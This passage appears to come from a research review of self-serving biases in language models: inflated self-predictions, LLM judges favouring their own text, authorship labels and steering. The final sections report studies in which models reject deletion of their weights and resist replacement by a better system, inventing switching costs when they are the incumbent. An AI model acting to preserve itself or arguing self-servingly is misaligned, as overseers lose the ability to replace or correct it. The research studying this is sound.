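Apart from being flattering, the predictions contained very little about the particular model. When models were given only a description of the situations, their predictions of their own behaviour had a correlation of 0.04 with what they did. Showing them the exact test questions raised this to 0.24, but their predictions about AI agents in general matched their behaviour about as well, with a correlation of 0.28. The average of other models' predictions about themselves was a better match, at 0.35.

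Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models learned a shared picture of AI assistants from text about AI assistants. That would still be a kind of inheritance, but from different writing than the view usually refers to. It also doesn't explain the extra 15 points, because a model would draw on the same picture to answer about "you" and about "AI agents in general". The difference could come from the way people write about themselves, or equally from developers training a model to answer that it would never cheat.

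*Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025) reports that models also claim more altruism than they show. On a 1-to-7 questionnaire scale, 24 models rated their own altruism at 5.65 on average, which Andric converts to 77.5% of the possible range. The models then faced 17 choices between a selfish and a generous option, such as relaxing on a free Saturday or helping a neighbour move, and chose the generous one 65.6% of the time. Grok 4 Fast had the widest gap, claiming 89% and choosing generously 56% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose generously slightly more often than it claimed (85% compared with 81%), and Llama 3.1 8B did so by a wide margin (62% compared with 45%).

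The gap of 12 points is hard to interpret because the two percentages measure different things. Someone can sincerely agree that helping others matters and still advise against giving away an entire $100, which was one of the choices. A harder set of choices would have lowered the 65.6% without any model being more hypocritical. The prompt also framed the choices as advice to a friend, to discourage evasive answers, so any money or Saturdays given up would be the friend's. The comparison between models is more informative because they all faced the same questions and choices. Models that claimed more altruism tended to choose it more often, but the correlation (0.36) was too weak to rule out chance with 24 models.

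Roles strongly affect how confident a model sounds. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, had GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B estimate how many of ten science questions they would answer correctly, both as themselves and while playing other people. All three gave higher estimates when playing an expert than as themselves, and lower ones when playing a layperson. GPT-4o and Llama also gave lower estimates when playing a randomly chosen person, while Claude's were about the same as its own. Their actual accuracy barely changed with the role. The score compared two gaps:

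overplacement = (estimate − accuracy when playing another person) − (estimate − accuracy as itself).

If a model gets six questions right in both roles but predicts seven as itself and four as a layperson, the score is (4 − 6) − (7 − 6) = −3. A negative score means that the model rates itself above the other person.

This is good evidence for one part of the inheritance view. GPT-4o answers just as well when it plays a layperson, so the lower estimate can only come from what the word "layperson" suggests. Llama and Claude also gave lower estimates when playing women than when playing men. Lehr and colleagues found that a model's own name can have a similar influence. But the experiment is weak evidence of a better-than-average effect, because a model that rates itself above a random member of the public at university physics is very probably right.

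*Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) had models compare their own answers with other models' answers, then checked their votes against objectively correct answers. Stronger models overestimated how often they beat the others, in one case estimating a 73% win rate when the actual rate was 66%. Weaker models underestimated themselves and often preferred another model's reasoning when their own answer was correct.

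This is the reverse of both the human pattern, in which low scorers overestimate themselves most, and the pattern random guessing would produce.

Some strong models nevertheless seem to underrate themselves. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior*, had five models explain which kinds of business are risky for payment companies, and then score all five explanations out of ten. GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored their own explanations 0.33 and 0.31 points lower than the other four models did on average, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 scored theirs 0.77 and 0.71 points higher.

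The researchers also asked 26 people from the payments industry to score the same work, and the models' scores averaged 0.46 points higher than theirs. GPT-5.1 and Claude did not underrate themselves relative to these experts, and both came within about 0.2 points of the experts' scores. They had therefore seemed modest mostly because the other judges were lenient. Wang and colleagues suggest that training in self-criticism may have made the two models harsher on themselves, but the comparison with experts leaves little harshness to explain. Anyone who holds the inheritance view still has to explain why two of the five models rated their own work about right while two others overrated it considerably, since all five must have learned from much of the same human writing.

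### Whether models notice what influenced them

Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, tested whether models can tell when a user has influenced their answer. They asked eleven leading models factual questions, each with a user's suggested answer, and told them to finish by naming any outside information they had relied on. They then removed the suggestion and asked each question four more times. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer when it saw the suggestion, but at most once in the four attempts without it.

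Nine of the eleven models acknowledged an influential suggestion in only 1% to 31% of cases. GPT-5 mini did so in 71% and GPT-5.5 in 55%, but they also credited many suggestions that had made no difference (65% and 23%). The overall measure averages two rates:

balanced accuracy = ½ · (influential suggestions acknowledged + other suggestions correctly left out).

GPT-5.5 gets (0.55 + 0.77)/2, or 0.66, the highest score in the group. GPT-5 mini gets (0.71 + 0.35)/2, or 0.53. A model that always credited the user, or never did, would get 0.50.

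Models are also bad at working out how they would have judged without a piece of information. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 and a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 65 decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. Some versions stated the person's race and gender, and others left them out. The researchers measured each model's leaning towards "yes" in logits, where each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

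Stating race and gender moved GPT-4.1's answers by 3.85 logits on average, enough to turn even odds into 47 to 1. When the researchers asked it to answer as it would have without knowing these facts, its answers were even further, 9.24 logits, from those it actually gave without them. Qwen's error grew from 1.34 to 5.46 logits. The request reduced some of the systematic favouring of particular groups, but it made the models worse at reproducing their own unbiased judgements. Research on hindsight has shown that people have similar trouble setting aside what they know. Unlike a person, a model can send the question, without the biasing facts, to a fresh copy of itself. Both models sometimes did this when given the option, and then mostly accepted the copy's answer.

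Neither experiment asked models about anyone else's bias, so neither tests for a bias blind spot. Blandfort and Pawar's comparison comes closer, since giving in to a user's objections is a bias, and models predicted less harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general. Models may therefore have a human-like blind spot, but the evidence for it is the same 15-point difference that assistant training could have produced.

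Models also probably did not learn from human writing to overlook what influences their answers, since a program that cannot observe its own workings would miss these influences whatever it had read. Zhou and colleagues trained four open models on many of the models' own answers, each with a correct statement of whether outside information had changed it. Balanced accuracy rose from between 0.49 and 0.80 to between 0.85 and 0.90. Human writing contains few such examples, because people seldom find out what they would have concluded without a piece of information. Models may therefore miss influences more because they lacked good examples than because they picked up a habit of denial.

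### Buying and selling prices

Owners usually ask more for a thing than they would have paid to get it. In experiments published in 1990, Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler gave coffee mugs to some students, who then asked about twice as much for them as other students offered. This endowment effect resembles the IKEA effect, but people need only own the thing, not make it.

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, asked models to name a buying price and a selling price for the same ordinary objects, with otherwise identical descriptions. They measured the effect as

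average selling price − average buying price,

which is positive for people. It was negative for Qwen3-4B, the small reasoning model that they studied most closely, and for the other reasoning models they tried. Rewording the task did not bring the human pattern back.

One explanation Tak and colleagues offer is that developers train models to be so helpful that they quote fair prices rather than self-serving ones. This would explain a difference of zero better than a negative one, since a fair price is the same for buyer and seller. For the difference to be negative, a model would have to go beyond fairness and favor the other party, quoting a higher price as a buyer than as a seller.

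Human writing could also explain the reversal. Second-hand listings are common online, and their sellers usually ask less than the object cost new. A model that has learned from both shops and second-hand listings might therefore name a higher price when buying a mug than when selling one, even if assistant training did nothing to cause the difference. Researchers could check this by telling the model that the mug is new in both cases and that an identical one is on sale for a stated price.

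A more basic difficulty is that the model's ownership is only stated in the prompt, while the students in 1990 had a mug on the desk in front of them and could take it home. It would be fairer to compare the model with people who only imagine owning a mug.

### Political loyalty

If models had absorbed people's habit of reasoning towards the conclusion they want, the instructions that bring out this habit in people should also work on models. Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, repeated four studies of political opinion with ten models. In one of the original studies, people read about a 2007 American energy law. Those who expected to have to justify their party loyalty moved towards their party's position on the law, but those asked to justify their opinion of the law itself did not.

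Pate and colleagues gave the models the same information, instructions and questions as participants in the human studies, and checked whether the same versions raised or lowered support for a policy. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two sets of results rank the versions identically and around 0 when the rankings are unrelated. The highest value was 0.53, for GPT-4o mini on the energy law, but the same model scored −0.26 in a study about oil drilling and immigration. No model followed the human results closely in any of the four studies. The researchers had to exclude several models because they gave no opinion too often, including Claude 4.5 Haiku, which was excluded from all four comparisons.

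A defender of the inheritance view can point out that these models had no party, and that being asked to justify party loyalty should matter only to someone who has one. (The paper calls them "base" models, meaning that they had no assigned persona, but all of them had been through assistant training.) Earlier studies did find something like motivated reasoning in models with an assigned political identity. However, when Pate and colleagues added demographic descriptions for some of the models in one study, the results still did not resemble people's.

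### How much later training can explain

Models make excuses as people do, though the tendency is weaker and does not always take the same form. They also often describe themselves in flattering terms and fail to notice what influences them. They do not show the endowment effect, and, at least without a persona, they do not respond to political loyalty as people do. Supporters of the inheritance view attribute these exceptions to assistant training, which could have removed habits that a model had already learned.

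That explanation is convincing where a model's interests would conflict with a user's. GPT-5.1 took the blame far more readily when an agent was working with a person than with another agent, as one would expect if developers had trained it to defer to people. Low selling prices fit less well, though one would not expect a helpful assistant to bargain hard. Training models to avoid taking sides in politics would also explain why some gave no opinion on the policies.

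Other exceptions have little to do with serving users. Politeness doesn't explain why weak models underestimate how often their answers are best while strong ones overestimate it. Nor does it explain why Llama's agents, whose only partner was another agent, connected boldness more with credit than with blame. And avoiding political questions can't explain why the models that did answer matched people poorly.

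Assistant training could also have produced some of the resemblances. Developers want a model to describe itself as honest and helpful, and a model trained to do so might predict less cheating for itself than for other AI agents even if people had never written boastfully. Andric similarly suggests that training may reward models for expressing good values but not for acting on them. If so, a flattering self-description comes from the developers' idea of a good assistant, and its likeness to human vanity is partly a coincidence.

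The inheritance view therefore risks becoming impossible to test, because its supporters can attribute every resemblance to people to human writing and every difference to later training. Running the same experiments on a model before and after its assistant training would avoid this problem. If the view is right, the earlier version should already produce excuses when a story casts it as the one who failed, and should set a higher price for selling a mug than for buying one.

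Another way to test this view is to compare a model's answers across languages. Self-serving attribution is much weaker in Asian samples than in American ones, so if models learn it from what people write, the same model should show less of it in Japanese than in English. Assistant training would not obviously produce that difference, because developers want a model to be equally helpful in both languages.

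## Whether the bias depends on recognising one's own text or on an authorship label

On the artifact view, self-preference comes from poor judgement or familiar wording, which can affect a score even if the judge doesn't know who wrote the text. On the self-image view, a favourable self-image can affect a score only once the model has connected the text with itself, either by recognising its own writing or by being told who the author is. Researchers have tested both possibilities by training models to recognise their own text, disguising that text, and attaching true and false authorship labels to it.

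On the commitment view, a label should matter much less than whether the text appears in the model's own turn. On the inheritance view, the words "your own" might be enough by themselves to produce the bias, since people tend to speak well of whatever is theirs.

### Teaching a model to recognise its own summaries

Panickssery and colleagues proposed in 2024 that models prefer their own text because they recognise it. They showed GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 pairs of news summaries and asked each model which one it had written and, in a separate conversation, which one it preferred. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time.

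They then trained GPT-3.5 on 500 articles, giving it the right answer to the authorship question each time. As a check, they trained other copies on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary. The table shows each copy's average confidence in its own summaries for one set of articles, where 0.5 means no leaning either way:

| Extra training | "Which did you write?" | "Which do you prefer?" |
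|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Pick its own summary | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Pick the more readable summary | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Pick the longer summary | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Pick the summary with more vowels | 0.18 | 0.17 |

Before GPT-3.5 was trained to recognise its own summaries, it slightly preferred other summaries. Afterwards, it almost always preferred its own, although the training did not involve preferences.

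Panickssery and colleagues noted that a correlation between recognition and preference doesn't prove that one causes the other. A third factor could produce both. For example, a model may prefer a summary because it judges it to be better, and identify it as its own for the same reason.

The training results are stronger evidence than a correlation alone, because the researchers deliberately changed recognition. They also count the unrelated tasks as support for the link, since recognition and preference still moved together. But in those same results, the copy trained to pick longer summaries seems to have kept picking them whatever the question was, even though its own summaries were presumably the shorter ones. The prompts used nearly the same wording for every task and always asked for "1" or "2". A simpler explanation may therefore be that a copy trained to pick its own summaries also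 kept picking them when the question changed, without judging them better because it recognised them as its own.

### Claiming whatever looks good

*Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, found that quality is an important third factor. It tested 21 models from seven developers on summaries, conversations, safety questions and code. Models recognised their own text better when they compared two texts than when they saw only one, and better when the texts were in a user's message than in the model's own earlier turns. Results also varied with the kind of text. These differences help to explain why earlier researchers disagreed about whether models can recognise their own writing.

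St. Amand and colleagues compared each judge's accuracy at recognising its own text with the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, where a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of people's votes. When judges compared two texts in a user's message, their accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points for every 100 points they were rated above the rival. They were nearly always right against much weaker rivals. Against stronger ones they did worse than chance, because they claimed the rival's text as their own.

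The researchers call this a "quality heuristic": a model claims text as its own if it rates the text as good. They also tested this by asking judges, in almost the same words, which of the two texts was better. Judges that chose their own text as better also tended to claim it, with an R² of 0.61 to 0.89 across kinds of text. (R² is the share of variation in one measure that the other accounts for. These values correspond to correlations of about 0.78 to 0.94.) When judges saw one text at a time, R² ranged from 0.04 to 0.75, partly because most scores in that format were close to chance.

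Preference could therefore cause apparent recognition, instead of the other way round. For example, a teacher who assumes an unsigned worksheet is their own because it is good hasn't recognised it.

The same problem affects a result from Pombal and colleagues, who asked judges which outputs they had written. Self-preference was stronger for outputs the judges claimed as their own, with a ratio of 1.88 on code. But a judge that overrates a program is more likely both to claim it and to mark it as passing tests it failed, so the ratio doesn't show that recognition made the judge lenient.

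Quality does not fully explain judges' success at identifying their own text, though. St. Amand and colleagues estimated how well each judge would identify its own text in paired comparisons against a rival with the same rating, and the estimate was above chance for 21 of 23 judges (counting some models twice, with and without reasoning). A judge could still score above chance without recognising its own text if it favours its own style and labels the text it favours as its own.

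*Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2024) provides better evidence that recognition is real, at least in one small model. Llama 3 8B Instruct could tell its own text from human text even after the researchers trimmed both to the same length, but the base model, which had no assistant training, could not. The Instruct model's claims of authorship correlated only weakly with perplexity (0.16 or less), so it was relying on something other than how familiar the text was. But once the lengths were equal, it could barely tell its own text from that of other AI assistants, so it may have learned to recognise the style of assistants in general more than its own.

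### Training a model to claim another model's text

St. Amand and colleagues also trained three small open models to recognise their own text, then had them rank many models' answers to 805 requests. After training on pairs of conversational answers, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B ranked its own answers 0.76 places higher than before, and Qwen 3.0 30B ranked its own 0.45 places higher. Llama 3.1 8B ranked its own answers lower after five of its seven kinds of training, but this may be noise.

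The study trained models to claim another model's text as their own. After GPT-OSS learned to claim Qwen's text, it ranked Qwen's answers 1.14 places higher. After Qwen learned to claim text by GPT-OSS 120B, a larger relative of the first model, it ranked that model's answers 0.33 places higher. St. Amand and colleagues argue that preference followed believed authorship. Better recognition of style alone would not explain why the judges favoured the model whose text they had learned to claim.

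This is suggestive, but the objection to the GPT-3.5 experiment applies here too. Training GPT-OSS to claim Qwen's text as its own also repeatedly rewards it for picking that text. The shift in rankings was largest after training on paired comparisons, the format closest to judging, as one would expect if the models had carried over a habit of picking the rewarded text. But ranking many answers is a different task from choosing between two, and training on single texts also raised the models' rankings of their own answers, by 0.14 places for GPT-OSS and 0.37 for Qwen.

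To help decide between these explanations, researchers could run a further control in which they train GPT-OSS to pick exactly the same texts when asked "Which of these did Qwen write?" If Qwen's answers then rose just as far in the rankings, GPT-OSS treating the texts as its own would have added nothing to the rise.

### Disguising the text

If recognition causes the bias, disguising a model's text should weaken the bias. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* tested this with questions about long passages that the judge had answered wrongly and a rival correctly. Judges chose their own wrong answers less often when two words in those answers were replaced with synonyms. People who compared 500 altered answers with the originals saw no difference in quality. The swaps had less effect on judges when the altered answer came from another model.

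Recognition fell as well, but in some models by far too little to explain the change. Mistral-Small chose the rival's correct answer 27% of the time before the swaps and 34% afterwards, while its accuracy at recognising its own answers fell only from 8% to 7%. So a model that almost never recognised its answers still chose its own wrong ones about 73% of the time. (The two measures may not cover exactly the same answers, and some of the 73% is surely plain error, which the matched-answer control would remove.)

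Familiarity may better explain the effect of the synonyms. Changing a few words raises a text's perplexity most for the model that wrote it, and some detectors of machine-written text rely on this. Swapping in synonyms would then make a judge's own answer less familiar to it, but would barely change how familiar another model's answer is.

The researchers next had each judge rewrite the rival's answer in the judge's own words, so that style no longer revealed the author. Judges then recognised their own answers more often and also chose their own wrong answers more often, although the researchers had expected the bias to shrink further. The judge apparently picked the answer it agreed with and guessed that it had written that one. That guess is sensible because a model usually agrees with what it wrote, but it makes recognition a result of the judgement rather than its cause.

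Style still affected some judges' choices. When the researchers attached a judge's own explanation to the rival's correct option, the three stronger models became more likely to choose that option.

### Brand names and reputation

Changing only the authorship label avoids many of these problems. Panickssery and colleagues did this by adding the author's name to each summary, either correctly or with the two names swapped. GPT-4's average confidence in its own one-sentence summaries was 0.73 with the correct names and 0.32 with the swapped ones. For summaries made up of several highlights, swapping the names lowered its confidence only from 0.94 to 0.89, possibly because GPT-4 already strongly preferred its own highlights without any names.

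A model's name also carries a reputation. Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each write a blog post on each of ten topics and vote for the best post on every topic. Without names, each model gave its own posts between 45% and 50% of its votes. When each post showed the name of the model that wrote it, the share of votes Claude gave its own posts rose from 47% to 60%, while Gemini's fell from 45% to 11%.

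Claude's result looks like vanity until one compares it with the others. ChatGPT and Gemini also gave Claude's named posts at least 54% of their votes. To separate self-preference from reputation, one can subtract the other judges' opinion of a name:

self-preference for a name = judge's vote for its own name − other judges' vote for that name.

Claude's rivals also rated it highly, which accounts for nearly all of its apparent self-preference and leaves at most six percentage points unexplained. Gemini rated itself low, as the other models did. Ten topics are too few for precise figures, but the experiment shows that a researcher who tested only Claude could easily mistake a high rating that other models share for self-preference.

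### Labels that say only "your own"

Chae and colleagues left out model names to keep reputations from influencing the scores. Ten models each chose sets of 20 story ingredients, such as an event or a character, from a shared list of 200. The researchers then paired a set chosen by the judge with a set chosen by another model that the judge had scored almost equally without labels. Each judge scored both sets again, once with the label "your own selection" and once with "another language model".

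All ten judges gave higher scores under the "your own" label, and false labels affected scores as much as true ones. Compared with their unlabelled scores, six judges gave higher scores to sets labelled as their own and lower scores to sets labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised scores for sets labelled as its own, and GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for sets labelled as another model's.

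Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with research proposals that a separate model had rewritten in a uniform style. The "your own" label raised scores for novelty, excitement and overall quality, but lowered scores for feasibility by 0.12 points out of ten. If the judges generally favoured whatever was labelled as their own, they would have scored feasibility higher too. They may have expected proposals they considered more novel to be harder to carry out.

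*Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026) also used brand names, but its first study used texts that no model had written. Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon scored the writing in four documents by Popov, including an exam answer and part of a popular book. Only the filename changed, for example from "Document_from_Claude" to "Document_from_Gemini". Each model scored each document 152 times under each of six filenames. In a second study, the three models wrote 90 texts and scored them under eight filenames.

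The table shows how much the judge's own label raised or lowered scores:

| What models judged | Labels compared | Effect of the judge's own label | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story ingredients | "Your own" or "another language model" | +0.43 | 1–7 |
| Research proposals, overall | "Your own" or "another language model" | +0.20 | 1–10 |
| Human-written documents | Own brand or rival brands | GPT −0.04, Claude −0.10, Gemini +0.05 | 0–10 |
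| The judge's own texts | Own brand or rival brands | GPT +0.02, Claude +0.02, Gemini +0.16 | 0–10 |

Claude's +0.02 could be chance. Popov's other averages are statistically reliable but mostly too small to matter, and they point in different directions.

However, averages can hide larger effects on individual documents. Claude scored the book extract 0.56 points lower under its own name than under its rivals' names, and the exam answer 0.75 points higher. A filename can therefore change a document's score substantially even if the judge does not consistently favour its own brand.

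A brand name is also a weaker clue than the words "your own". To favour itself, the judge has to know which brand it belongs to, and a model can get this wrong if no system prompt tells it. Popov's null results therefore count less against the self-image view than a null result in Chae and colleagues' experiment would have.

But some of Chae and colleagues' effect may come from the label "another language model". All three of Popov's judges scored model-written texts about 0.1 points lower under a model's name than under a person's. Chae and colleagues' label might likewise lower a score because it associates the work with machine writing, rather than because it attributes the work to someone else. Adding the label "a person's selection" would help to separate these explanations.

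### Steering a model from the inside

A model represents each token as a list of numbers, called activations, which it revises layer by layer. Researchers can compare the average activations in two situations and treat the difference as a direction. Steering means adding that direction to the activations to push the model towards one of the two situations.

Ackerman and Panickssery found a direction in Llama 3 8B's activations by comparing texts the model had correctly identified as its own with texts it had correctly identified as someone else's. Adding this direction made Llama identify almost any text as its own, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. Removing the direction altogether cut Llama's claims of authorship from about 50% to under 30%, so Llama evidently used it. Applying the direction only to the words of a text, and not to Llama's reply, also changed which of two texts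 Llama identified as its own.

It is less clear what the direction represents. The texts that matched it best were cheerful and conversational, and those that matched it worst were unpleasant or technical. It may partly represent an assistant-like style, which a judge could also favour regardless of who wrote the text.

Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Mirror*, looked for a direction behind self-preference in Llama 3.1 8B, a slightly later model. Llama chose between its own news summaries and GPT-3.5's, and a majority vote among three other models served as the standard of quality. The researchers derived directions by two methods, both with authorship hidden and with labels such as "your response". The table shows how often steering reversed Llama's votes:

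| Method | Authorship | Undeserved votes for itself | Deserved votes for itself | Deserved votes for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference | Hidden | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Average difference | Labelled | 97% | 93% | 20% |
| Optimisation | Hidden | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Optimisation | Labelled | 23% | 78% | 83% |

An ideal correction would reverse only the undeserved votes. The average-difference method mostly moved votes from Llama to GPT-3.5, whether or not Llama deserved them. The optimised directions also reversed many deserved votes. Barzdukas and colleagues conclude that self-preference probably involves more than one direction, or a pattern that a single direction can't capture.

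Steering worked both with and without labels, which they also see as evidence of a partly linear representation. That would fit a model that uses one internal signal for "mine", whether it infers authorship from the style or reads it from a label. But a direction that only represented "choose GPT-3.5's summary" would produce the same result. A more direct test would add Ackerman and Panickssery's authorship direction to a rival's text while the model judged its quality. If this raised the score more than adding a cheerfulness direction did, claims of authorship and judgements of quality would seem to share a representation.

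### When labels matter

The effects in the label experiments differ less in size than the headlines suggest. Chae and colleagues found an effect of 0.43 points, about 7% of the range of their scale, and one of about 2% for research proposals. Stating an author had a similarly small effect on ratings of code.

Labels seem to matter most when the judge has little else to go on, as with a list of story ingredients or a one-sentence summary. They add less when the judge already has a strong preference based on the text. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, eight models ranked one another's answers to 620 questions from doctors. The measure was

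bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own author,

so a high-quality answer gains nothing by being good. With names hidden, all eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. Revealing the names reduced the bias by 0.09 places. Popov's results for unlabelled texts are similar. Gemini scored its own texts 0.55 points higher than their general quality would predict, and GPT 0.34 points higher, while Claude scored its own 0.28 points lower. All these gaps are larger than the average effects of the judges' own names.

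A bias that appears without labels could still depend on a model recognising its own text, but the evidence for this is fairly weak. In a second medical experiment, the models ranked consultations with simulated patients. Longer consultations gave a judge more of its own writing to recognise, yet the bias was about the same after two turns as after eight. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), which analyses experiments on models' preference for machine-written text, detected no extra preference for a model's own text.

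### What each view can explain

The artifact view explains most of the bias found when authorship is hidden. It explains why Mistral-Small favoured its own answers even when it didn't recognise them, and why judges preferred their own wrong answers even after the rival answers had taken on the judges' style. It is less able to explain the effect of labelling an answer "your own", though its defenders can say that this effect is modest and that most real judging doesn't include such labels.

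The self-image view explains the effect of the label "your own" most naturally, especially since that effect appeared in all ten judges. It fits Gemini's results less well, because Gemini voted for its own posts much less once they carried its name. It also doesn't explain why, without labels, some judges favour their own answers and others favour other models'. By the count in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, eight of the 20 judges that Yang and colleagues tested favoured their own answers and nine favoured other models'.

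The commitment view correctly predicts that a label in a new conversation will have a fairly small effect. The phrase "your own selection" also implies that the judge has already made a choice, so Chae and colleagues may have measured a weak form of commitment. But this view doesn't explain a preference for unlabelled text in a new conversation. It also has to assume some form of recognition, because judges were more lenient towards their own code than towards another model's code when each appeared in the judge's own turn. St. Amand and colleagues found that models have a slight ability to recognise their own text. When both texts appeared in the judge's earlier turns, the estimates for all 12 judges were above chance against equally rated rivals, though three were too close to chance to be sure.

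The inheritance view can explain the effect of reputations. Models are trained on a great deal of text about Claude and Gemini, and about people's distrust of machine writing, so those names probably carry associations that affect their judgements. The view can also explain why the label "your own" helps a text and "another language model" hurts it, if people write that way about their own work and other people's. It explains little about unlabelled text, where the prompt gives the model no role or owner to imitate.

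## Whether anything in a model does the work of a motive

A model acting as a judge may recognise its own text without having any motive to make that text win. Even the effect of the label "your own" could be learned from the way people write about their own work. We would need a clearer idea of what a motive would be in a program to show that a model favours itself for anything like the reason the father at the science fair does.

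### Three senses of "motive"

A motive can be a felt need, such as the wish to stop feeling bad about a low mark. It can also be a functional goal, a state that steers reasoning towards one conclusion by any available means, whether or not anything is felt. In the weakest sense, a motive is a disposition that training happened to reward.

Suppose the girl's family sends a lawyer to the science fair to argue for her poster. The lawyer may not care who wins, but if the judges doubt the poster's originality, she will praise its accuracy, and if they find an error, she will call it minor. She has the father's goal without his feelings. Now suppose one of the judges is a retired teacher whose headmaster used to praise him for generous marking. He still gives everyone nine out of ten, but he has only a disposition, not a goal. If the fair switches from marks to rankings, his habit no longer helps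 the girl, while the lawyer will change her argument to suit the new system.

The fake-pill experiments are the most direct human evidence for a felt need, but that evidence is modest. Kunda's study of coffee drinkers supports a functional goal, since the women whom the article threatened doubted it more than men with the same habit did, but it doesn't show whether a feeling was responsible. Goals and feelings are hard to separate in people because wanting something usually involves feeling something. Some human bias surely also comes from dispositions, such as a habit of expecting success that persists when it no longer fits the facts.

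A model could have a functional goal or a rewarded disposition without feeling anything. It could have a felt need only if models have experiences. Anthropic says in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, that it remains deeply uncertain about this. Experiments on what models choose can't settle that question, but they can help distinguish a goal from a rewarded disposition.

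### Teaching a model what "I" refers to

If a model has a goal of protecting itself, its resistance should depend on what it takes itself to be. Hao and Ho (2026) tested this with five open models in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*. They trained copies of each on 1,200 questions and answers that defined "I" as one of five things: the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the process running at that moment, the family of related models, the model's objective, or its preferences. The answers also specified what would count as the end of that self. Another model reviewed every answer to keep out wishes, intentions and value judgements.

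A maintainer then proposed to end one of the five things, with no effect on the quality or cost of the work. Copies that identified with their weights rejected the deletion of those weights 45 percentage points more often than the original models did. Copies that identified with the running process rejected its termination 52 points more often. The increases were smaller for copies that identified with the family (27 points), the preferences (24) or the objective (8). Rejections became less common in 14 of the 20 combinations where the proposal threatened something other than the copy's own "I", so the copies hadn't become more likely to reject proposals in general.

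This is a version of the threat test, because the maintainer made the same proposals to every copy and only their consequences for the copy differed. The training defined "I" but included no wish for it to continue. That wish, or the habit of writing as if one had it, must have come from earlier training on human writing, which has many characters who don't want to stop existing.

Hao and Ho also asked whether the copies would accept a shutdown that deleted their weights if another system took over the work. The table shows how often they approved:

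| "I" refers to | Identical system takes over | Unrelated model takes over |
|---|---|---|
| No special training | 47% | 58% |
| Weights | 74% | 18% |
| Family | 74% | 28% |
| Objective | 95% | 52% |
| Preferences | 84% | 13% |
| Running process | 11% | 5% |

Copies that identified with their weights mostly accepted the shutdown when the same weights survived elsewhere. A fixed habit of refusing deletion would have produced the same answer in both columns. This is the best evidence in these studies for a functional goal, since the resistance faded when the weights were safe. It is a little like testing whether a bias shrinks when a need is met, but the surviving copy bears directly on the decision, unlike the reassurance in the experiment with athletes.

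The result also has an explanation that doesn't require a lasting goal. The training answers specified when the self would end, so a model could infer whether the shutdown would end the self and then reply as a character who wants to live would. All the choices were hypothetical, and Hao and Ho trained each copy only once, so they couldn't measure how much the results would vary with repeated training.

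Another of their experiments is harder to explain by a goal of survival. The copies prepared training examples for a successor and could devote half of them to one meaning of "I". They chose their own meaning in 67% to 88% of replies. Even the copies that identified with the running process chose it in 69% of replies, although no successor could be that process. The copies may simply have been teaching what their own training had presented as true.

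### Turning down a better replacement

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models for self-protection without giving them any special training. In each of 1,000 scenarios, a model saw the test scores of a system in use and of a candidate that was better on average, and had to say whether to switch. Each model answered every scenario twice, once as the system in use and once as the candidate. The self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which a model answers "keep" in the first role and "switch" in the second.

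The rate exceeded 40% for 13 of the 23 models. It was 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 20.3% for GPT-5.1, 61.3% for GPT-5.2 and 77.7% for Grok 4 Fast. A model that chose at random each time would have a rate of 25%, but it would also make the opposite pair of choices, against itself in both roles, 25% of the time. Migliarini and colleagues found that pair to be extremely rare, which suggests that random choice doesn't explain the lower rates either.

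These results bear most directly on the ambiguity test. The bias was strongest when the candidate led by less than two percentage points, and it weakened as the lead grew. The models also changed their criteria. In the role of the system in use, they brought up switching costs and operational risks that the scenario hadn't mentioned. As the candidate, they dismissed the same costs and called the small gain important. Someone with an honest view about switching costs would hold it in both roles. (Li and colleagues' ambiguous failures gave models similar room, but those models could only pick one of two explanations.)

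The prompts gave the model a side, so it may have been arguing for that side as a lawyer would for a client. Migliarini and colleagues tried to address this by also asking the models to decide as outside evaluators. The models' answers as the candidate replacement tended to match their answers as outside evaluators, but the most biased models' answers as the system in use did not. They conclude that the distortion comes mainly from resisting replacement. But the candidate was always better on average, so a model that argued for itself in both roles would look sensible as the candidate and biased as the system in use. Adding scenarios with a worse candidate would show whether the models resist replacement or just argue for whichever side they are on.

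Small additions to the prompt made a large difference. The table shows the self-preservation rate for two versions of Qwen3-30B:

| Added to the prompt | Version without reasoning | Version with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.6% | 33.2% |
| A competitor will answer too | 81.4% | 38.9% |
| The new model is a fine-tuned version of the old one | 67.9% | 16.7% |
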